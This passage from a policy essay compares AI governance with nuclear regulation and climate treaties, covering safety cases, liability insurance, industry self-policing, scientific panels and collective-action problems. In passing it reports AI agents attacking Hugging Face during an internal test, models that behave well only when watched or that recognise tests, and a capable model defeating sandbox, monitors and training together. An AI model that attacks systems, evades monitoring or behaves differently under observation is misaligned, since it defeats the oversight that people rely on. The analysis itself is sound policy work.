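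Developers would support their case with evidence about how a model behaves in tests, what happens inside it and how they trained it. They would also present evidence about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one proposed test, testers would mix honest models with models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. Both kinds would give identical answers, so the developer would have to tell them apart by examining their internals. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

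Their limits also don't specify a unit. The NRC's benchmark is per reactor per year, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to a model, a company or a year. If it applies to each model and the industry releases 100 models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 1,000 a year. Nuclear figures are also easy to misstate when borrowing them. According to *Taking control* (2023), a reactor developer must show a less than 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. But the NRC's goal is for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to comparable risks people already face, a distinction that Wasil and colleagues make in a footnote.

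Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn’t law*, start from the main difficulty, which is that nobody can directly analyse or audit a neural network against a rule. They would still use an expert agency like those that worked for aviation and nuclear power, with the authority to license developers, require disclosure and intervene quickly. They also want formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, but this is more a research programme than a rule, since few such proofs exist for frontier models.

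Several authors want developers to write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British nuclear regulators have long required one. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four arguments a developer could make about an AI system: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to check, but it stops holding as models improve.

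OpenAI now accepts much of this in principle. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also describes its safeguards as defence in depth. Frontier models train without live internet access, monitors watch what they do, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out.

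### Can anyone list the ways an AI system fails?

A fault tree for a reactor starts from a parts list. Engineers know what each pump is for and have records of how often similar pumps break. No engineer can identify which of an AI model's weights keep it from lying, and the next model will have different weights. *Taking control* calls for reactor-style risk assessment for AI but says that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that nobody can yet build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than today's, but it still calls for a project that builds such models to follow that standard strictly.

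Testing may not be able to supply the missing probabilities. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Software can run that many, but the tests have to resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Even if every test succeeded, a popular model that handles millions of requests a day could still fail many times a day, because the tests only limit the likely failure rate per attempt.

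The barriers around an AI system may also fail together. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 searched for weaknesses and shared what they found, whereas one diesel generator doesn't try to disable another. If OpenAI's sandbox, its monitors and the model's training each failed one time in 100, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. That figure doesn't hold if a single cause, a capable model pursuing the wrong goal, defeats all three. The blogger thezvi makes a broader version of this complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for more powerful ones.

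Some AI failures fit in a fault tree. A company can work out how an employee might copy the weights, which deployments have no monitor, or what happens if a network filter stops working. For the rest, reactor regulation in the 1950s and 1960s is a better precedent than Rasmussen's probabilities. A regulator could tell a developer to assume that its model is trying to escape and to show that the containment would hold. Early reactor regulators had an advantage, because they could calculate from physics how much heat a core could produce, and nobody can calculate the most that a new model can do. Putting the burden of proof on the developer still carries over to AI fairly well, but a regulator who demanded a figure like 1 in 100,000, at least for loss of control, would probably get a made-up number.

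### Who pays after an accident

In the 1950s electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers couldn't price the risk because they had no record of meltdowns. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started. Today the operator of each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. The operator's coverage pays even if a supplier was to blame, and after a serious accident victims don't have to prove negligence. The $16 billion limit is low for a bad accident, since compensation for Fukushima has already come to several times as much.

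*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, bases a detailed proposal on the same parallel. It covers only events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer's liability would be strict (victims need not show fault), exclusive (nobody else is liable) and limited, and insurance would be compulsory.

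Trout's main reason for compulsory insurance is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it has too little reason to be careful. If it had to carry $200 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. Trout also worries that the developers who most underestimate the danger will move fastest and win the market. Compulsory insurance would make them pay a premium in advance, based on someone else's estimate of the danger.

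He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. But in the example, the premium covers only a fifth of the expected damage, and an industry that had to pay for the rest arguably should be smaller.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on nuclear insurance, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each site, although the limits on their policies protect them from catastrophic losses. An insurer that owes at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $10 billion or $1 trillion.

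Deciding when the insurance should pay would also be harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Investigators can trace a radioactive release to a plant, but if a terrorist gets advice from three models and a textbook, it is unclear which developer caused the attack. Exclusive liability makes the most sense where the developer keeps control of the system, as a reactor operator does, and the least sense where the developer has published the model's weights.

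### The case that safety rules stopped nuclear power

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, draws the opposite lesson in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He claims that activists invented the precautionary principle (roughly, that a technology's promoters must show it is safe before using it) to stop civilian nuclear power. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He also says there that slowing AI will cost lives, and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he adds that some AI executives want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups.

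Andreessen is wrong about the principle's origin. It owes more to West German policy on air pollution than to any campaign against reactors. He could still be right about its effect, and the engineer Jack Devanney describes how such caution could keep nuclear power expensive in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). American rules require plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". If reactors become cheaper, their owners can afford more protection, so more protection becomes reasonable and the saving disappears. A rule requiring AI companies to make models as safe as reasonably achievable could work the same way, because a profitable company can always afford another test.

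This camp has influence in Washington, and the government is weakening the NRC, the agency that others want to copy for AI. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and he set an 18-month limit for decisions on new ones. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* criticises the 2025 orders for bringing the agency under White House supervision. Fierce Network reports that the administration also wants to cut the agency's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminate nearly 200 posts.

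*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, offers evidence on whether regulation made reactors expensive. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built in the world. In the United States, construction costs rose from under $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity for some plants begun in the late 1960s to as much as $11,000 for some finished after the Three Mile Island accident. Costs rose much less in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell. The paper concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

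Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the study had picked its data selectively and included misleading figures from early demonstration reactors. They also objected to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, a large part of the bill when a project takes ten years. These objections weaken the optimistic conclusion, but the American cost increase is so large that they don't overturn it. South Korea's success also needs qualifying, because the country shut several reactors in 2012 and 2013 after finding that suppliers had forged safety certificates.

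In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the cost of American nuclear plants into components and tracked each one over time. Indirect costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Productivity on recent projects was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected, and later plants of the same design cost more than the first.

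The effects of safety rules and bad management are hard to separate, because workers also look unproductive when they wait for an inspection or redo a weld after a rule changes. Regulation probably did a lot of damage, particularly when the rules changed halfway through construction, but it wasn't the only problem. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many of those decisions came before Three Mile Island, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than the utilities had forecast. South Korea and France also had regulators, yet they built many similar reactors in a row.

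The best evidence of what a country loses by giving up nuclear power comes from Germany, which shut down more than half its nuclear capacity in the years after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data to estimate how other plants would have run had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The version published in 2022 estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the shutdown worthwhile.

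These deaths are a statistical estimate, but they show that stopping a risky technology isn't automatically the cautious choice. They aren't evidence against licensing, because the German reactors were licensed when politicians closed them. The calculation is also hard to repeat for AI. Coal is a known alternative with measurable harms, but we can only guess which diseases a delayed AI system would have cured. The people who fear AI most also think its worst accident could kill everyone, which no one believes of a German reactor.

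The second camp has a stronger argument about delay. The NRC took about three and a half years to review the design of NuScale's small reactor. That is tolerable for a machine meant to run for 60 years, but a frontier model is often out of date within a year. A regulator that applied the NRC's procedure to every model would in practice ban new ones. It could avoid this by licensing the company and its training process, and keeping inspectors at the company to check what changes.

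### How the nuclear industry policed itself

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, spend a couple of weeks at each plant and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives hear how they compare at a private meeting. A poor grade embarrasses a company in front of the people whose opinion it values most, and the company may also pay higher premiums to the industry's own insurer, which requires INPO membership.

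The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known case. INPO had criticised its management for years with little result, and in 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing its past warnings with the company's board and the NRC. According to Trout, this led to the chief executive and the chief operating officer losing their jobs.

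American reactors ran at under 60% of capacity in 1980 and at around 90% from the early 2000s. INPO was not solely responsible, since the NRC also became stricter and competition in electricity markets rewarded reliable plants. But researchers who studied INPO, notably Joseph Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), judged it very effective.

The companies put up with this partly because most were regional monopolies, so they could share operating advice without losing customers. They also expected one more meltdown anywhere to turn the public against all of them, and since 1975 they had been liable for a share of one another's accident costs. The NRC would also step in if they failed to act.

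Fewer of these conditions hold for AI companies. They compete for the same customers, so an engineer visiting from a rival could take valuable know-how home, and a scandal at one company may send business to another. They do have some reason to fear a common backlash, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urges every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. A law that made them pay for each other's catastrophes, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear operators, would give them a more dependable reason to do so.

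### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it was called "morally binding". Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

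INPO was self-policing too, but one set of inspectors judged every plant by the same standards. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who measure different things. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The companies did promise to meet regularly and establish shared standards, and they could use those meetings to build something like INPO. Hatz describes another option from the research literature, in which private auditors work under public oversight and a public body evaluates the most safety-critical models itself.

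The promised *embedded evaluators* are closer to resident inspectors. Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving an outside team ongoing access like an employee's. The team would be able to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, to report incidents, and to examine training as well as finished models. His precedent was the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November.

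Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the agents did attack during an internal test, which supports the argument.

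Access alone may not be enough. The Federal Reserve had examiners inside large American banks before the 2008 crisis, but they failed to prevent it. An NRC inspector has a public salary and the backing of an agency that can shut the plant, whereas an AI evaluator is there because the company agreed. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and The Decoder reports that he had earlier called for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, with aviation as his example. With such an agency in place, an evaluator's warning would carry the kind of weight that INPO's did at Peach Bottom, where the NRC had already shut the reactors.

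## Lessons drawn from climate policy

Nobody outside a country can shut down its coal industry the way a nuclear regulator can shut down a dangerous plant. Carbon dioxide from any chimney warms the whole planet, so a government that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of the cuts but gets only a small share of the benefit. People who compare AI with climate change think restraint in AI has the same problem.

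### Who makes the comparison, and why

A company that builds a more capable model keeps the revenue. If the model helps somebody spread a disease or slips out of human control, people everywhere suffer, including those in countries with no AI industry. Scientists are warning about this, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for research behind today's neural networks. Part of the industry is fighting regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules. No single government can solve the problem, because its laws don't bind AI laboratories in other countries.

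The parallel with the oil industry is looser. Exxon's own scientists projected global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed doubts about the science. AI executives describe the dangers of AI openly, often in stronger terms than politicians use, but continue to develop it. Public denial is therefore a smaller obstacle in AI than it was in climate policy, but the commercial incentive to continue is just as strong.

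Most people who compare AI with climate change want to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In October 2023 Demis Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested starting with a body like the IPCC. Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a similar proposal in the *Financial Times* that month. There is less literature on the climate comparison than on the nuclear one, and the least on treaties. Economists have studied for decades why some environmental agreements hold and others fail, but few scholars have applied their work to AI in any detail.

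### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Hundreds of experts volunteer for this work, producing a new set of reports every five to seven years. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), governments give these reports weight because all 195 member states approve them.

IPCC authors write a first draft, and any interested expert can comment on it. They revise it and send a second draft to experts and governments, together with a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments then comment once more on the summary. The most recent assessment, the sixth, received 206,478 comments (IPCC, 2024). The authors must respond in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, comments and responses, so critics can look up how an objection was handled.

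The authors also have to use words for uncertainty in a fixed way. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. One expresses confidence, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. The other expresses probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
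| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down an estimate before discussion starts. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and give no confidence level.

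Under that rule, assessors would probably not assign a probability to a claim that future AI systems will escape human control. Governments might find this unhelpful, but it would be more honest than a made-up figure. Assessors could not use the thin evidence as an excuse to omit the subject, because Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

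At the end, government delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree on every sentence. Another IPCC (2024) fact sheet explains that scientists attend to make sure each change still matches the underlying report, which the governments accept as a whole without debating its wording. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets governments remove things they dislike. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that in one session Finland tried to have the summary identify fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out.

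Governments now disagree about the timetable as well. In October, they failed for the sixth meeting running to agree when to publish the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One group wants all three main reports before a formal review of the Paris Agreement in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want at least some of them later. Kenya's representative argues that scientists in poorer countries need the extra time to take part, while supporters of the faster timetable suspect oil producers of stalling. The United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, left in January 2026. In December, the remaining members agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*.

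*Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, written for The Conversation by a researcher who has studied the panel for 15 years, attributes the struggle partly to the panel's success. It argues that the more the reports matter in climate negotiations, the more politics enters into making them. An AI panel with real influence should expect the same.

### Two scientific panels for AI

Two international efforts on AI already resemble the IPCC. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the first, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The second is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.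 It has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists | Over 30 writers, over 100 experts in all | 40 members |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who only comment | Members serve independently of them |
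| How often | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Yearly, after a preliminary report in July 2026 |

Neither AI body lets governments edit the findings, so both can publish much faster than the IPCC. AI assessments need that speed because the technology changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A panel on the IPCC's schedule would have been describing systems that were no longer in use.

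Speed doesn't remove what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may get stuck with rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also says that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That protects the panel's reputation, but a new ability may spread before scientists reach consensus about it.

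Governments that are left out of the process can ignore the result. The International AI Safety Report's list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. A reasonable compromise might be to leave the yearly report to the scientists and ask governments to approve a page or two of basic findings every few years.

Even if a scientific panel settles what the danger is and every government approves its findings, little might change, because each government still has to decide whether to pay for reducing the danger. All member governments endorsed the IPCC's findings, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between its first assessment in 1990 and its sixth.

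### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined, governments phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the refrigerants known as CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which dealt with greenhouse gases, was much less successful. The United States signed but never ratified it, developing countries had no targets, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

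In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the costs and benefits of each treaty for the United States. A government study had estimated that Montreal would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, one estimate put the American benefits at $12 billion and the costs at $325 billion. These figures depend heavily on how economists value future lives and damage, but no plausible adjustment would make the two treaties similarly attractive to the United States.

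The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also gave other countries reasons to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer ones for switching. The chemical industry was developing substitutes it could sell at a profit. The first targets were modest, and governments tightened them as the substitutes improved.

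Kyoto's penalty was close to useless. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or leaving altogether. Governments designed the Paris Agreement of 2015 to avoid such refusals. Each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to do more every five years, but faces no penalty for failure. Almost every country joined, though the United States has since left twice. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected current policies to lead to about 2.8°C this century. Projections were well over 3°C when governments adopted the agreement, but cheaper solar power accounts for part of the improvement.

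### Free-riding in numbers

The economist Scott Barrett explains the difference using the concept of *self-enforcing* agreements. No world government can make a country keep a treaty, so joining and staying must be in each member's own interest. An example with invented numbers shows how hard that condition is to meet.

Suppose ten equal countries each earn 3.5 points by burning fossil fuels freely, and each country that stops spares all ten, itself included, one point of damage. Each country scores 10 if all ten stop and 3.5 if none do. If nine stop and one continues, that country scores 12.5, because it keeps its fuel earnings and benefits from the others' restraint. Economists call this *free-riding*. Whatever the others do, each country is 2.5 points better off if it continues.

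Some cooperation can survive. Four countries that stop together score 4 each, slightly more than the 3.5 each would get if nobody stopped. If one of them left, the other three would score only 3 each by keeping to the agreement, so they would leave too. The first country would then get 3.5 instead of 4, so it stays. A group of five is unstable because if one country leaves, the other four will keep to the agreement, and the one that left scores 7.5 instead of 5. The stable agreement therefore has four members out of ten, and most of the possible gain is lost. Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that treaties of this kind tend to achieve the least when the potential gains from cooperation are largest.

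William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed a *climate club* whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside. In 2015 he tested the idea with a model of the world economy. Without penalties, the only stable groups did very little, whereas small tariffs could support a large group making substantial cuts. A club has to reach a certain size before it can grow by itself. In the ten-country example, suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider a third of a point. With eight members the penalty is about 2.7 points, more than the 2.5 a country gains by free-riding, so the last two join. With seven members the penalty is only about 2.3, and the others stay out.

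AI developers expect a different kind of reward. Many believe that whoever builds the most advanced systems first will take most of the gain. In the AI version of the example, ten developers replace the countries, and a single prize of 35 points replaces the fuel earnings. Each developer who races has an equal chance of winning it. When all ten race, each can expect 3.5 points, the same as before. The scores below are for one country or developer and depend on what the other nine do.

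| Others holding back | It holds back | It emits (3.5 for every emitter) | It races (35 for one winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 12.5 | 44 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The gain from defecting is 2.5 points with carbon, however many others cooperate, but with the prize it rises from 2.5 points when everyone else races to 34 when everyone else holds back. The incentive to break an AI agreement would therefore be strongest when everyone else was complying, and a penalty as mild as a tariff would do little to deter defection.

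Much depends on whether a company would actually win the prize. A company whose rivals catch up in a few months wins far less than 35 points, and one that loses control of its system may win nothing. Convincing developers of either point would do more for restraint than another round of pledges. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" focuses on the penalty instead. It proposes what is in effect a climate club, with access to chips in place of tariffs. Losing access to advanced chips would hurt an outsider much more than a tariff would, unless the outsider could make its own.

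### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The example so far assumes that each bit of restraint prevents a bit of harm. Climate scientists also worry about thresholds, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet starts an unstoppable collapse. A threshold can help cooperation, because a country that free-rides may push everyone, including itself, past it.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). The students played in groups of ten. Each could put up to 20 chips into a common pool, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

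In one version the players knew the threshold was 150 chips. In another they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and most groups didn't even reach 100, so they were certain to lose the money.

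The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150, each player can give 15 chips at a cost of €6. If the other nine have given 135, those 15 chips save the player €15, so giving them is clearly worthwhile. With an uncertain threshold, each chip given beyond the first 100 lowers the risk by one percentage point. The player who gives it gains 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the payment, but may have to pay €1 for it. The group as a whole gains €2, so it does best if every chip is given, but each player would rather leave the €1 chips to others.

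The incentives change again if the players can narrow the range of possible thresholds. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each additional chip within that range cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who buys it alone. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour did differ sharply depending on whether uncertainty was above or below the level at which the incentives change.

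Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people can't control it, and experts disagree about whether such a point exists. If the experiment is any guide, this uncertainty will lead governments and companies to sign statements about catastrophic risk and then race anyway. The experiment is an imperfect guide because the students played for only a few euros, with no rivals to beat and nothing like a prize for the winner, but a prize would make cooperation harder. Research that located the danger more precisely would then have diplomatic as well as technical value. Negotiators could also agree on an artificial threshold, such as Baker's score on a hacking test, but people would fear crossing it only if they believed something bad would happen just beyond it.

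### Asking AI companies to slow down

A voluntary slowdown is a *collective-action problem*: all developers would gain from restraint, but each gains more by not holding back. In the table, a developer that holds back alone scores 1 instead of 3.5. Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to act alone. The company had promised to halt or withhold models if it couldn't guarantee proper safety measures in advance. Murgia writes in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in one-sided pledges. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

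One can see this change as a broken promise or as the correction of a promise that never made sense. Barrett's theory partly supports the second view, since a lone pause would have removed one competitor without stopping the race. But a pledge that lapses as soon as rivals get close offers no protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together in making its models more capable. Besides the embedded evaluators, he wanted common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed him, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The article also reports that in the first eight days of October, Anthropic launched a cheaper model called Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI began rolling out a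 new ChatGPT interface, and Google announced a workplace agent.

These releases don't prove bad faith, since a company can sell cheap models while it slows work on its most capable ones. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is slowing down, because nobody has defined the pace or said how much slower it should be. Murgia notes that there was little practical detail and that both Amodei and Altman insisted they would keep training new models. The arrangement resembles the Paris Agreement, in which each participant sets a target and faces no penalty for missing it, although the Paris targets are usually numerical.

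Climate negotiators found a way to protect countries that commit first. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. AI companies could similarly sign a pledge to stop at a given point that binds nobody until developers with, say, 90% of the world's frontier computing power have signed, so no company would lose ground by signing early. The pledge would still need inspections and a penalty, because Kyoto's threshold did nothing to stop Canada from leaving once the treaty was in force.

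### Would an agreed slowdown be a cartel?

International Business Times Australia reports that critics called the companies' informal agreement a cartel. The complaint has a sound basis in economics. When competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products and the companies save money on research. The leaders also keep their lead, which benefits those who proposed the agreement.

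American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from restricting output together, and a safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against bidding on price, although the society argued that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The history of pollution control also gives some reason to distrust agreements among competitors to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled through a consent decree.

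Antitrust law can also break up agreements that serve the public. Insurers formed a Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021 to cut emissions from the activities they insure. After Republican state attorneys general suggested in 2023 that the alliance might violate antitrust law, many of its largest members left, and it closed the following year.

The antitrust objection is a good argument against a private agreement on pace, but it is a poor argument against slowing down by other means. A government can require all developers to meet the same standard, and companies that obey a law aren't a cartel. The Defense Production Act also lets the American government approve certain voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would attend the talks, which might prevent the companies from using safety as an excuse to divide up the market. Both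 routes require a government that wants a slowdown, and President Trump has shown little interest in one.

### Where climate and AI differ

An AI agreement may be more achievable than thirty years of slow progress on climate would suggest, because AI computing power is concentrated in far fewer countries than carbon emissions are. China and the United States produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. They hold 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China, according to the UN panel's figures in The National. Two governments could therefore cover most of the problem without waiting for 190 others. This is probably the most encouraging difference between AI and climate, but it helps only if the two countries can trust or check each other, and they are much more direct rivals in AI than in carbon.

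Carbon also has an agreed unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so countries can set targets, compare them and trade permits. AI risk has no such unit, and training compute is a poor substitute as long as methods keep improving. Negotiators had to create the climate unit, which meant choosing a period over which to compare methane with carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century but about 80 over 20 years. They could make that choice because scientists can measure how much heat each gas traps, and nothing comparable connects compute to harm. An AI agreement could do without a unit by banning particular activities, such as training a model to copy itself onto other people's computers, but it could not offer the flexibility of a carbon market, in which one company pays another to cut more.

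Climate harm also builds up slowly. Each year's emissions add about two hundredths of a degree, so a treaty signed ten years late still prevents most of the later damage. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, a treaty signed a day late might be worthless, and the slow pace of climate talks would be a bad model. But the slow build-up was also one reason those talks went so badly, because politicians had to impose costs on voters now for benefits decades away. An AI disaster could happen while today's presidents and chief executives are still in office, so they have a stronger selfish reason to prevent one, if they believe the warnings.

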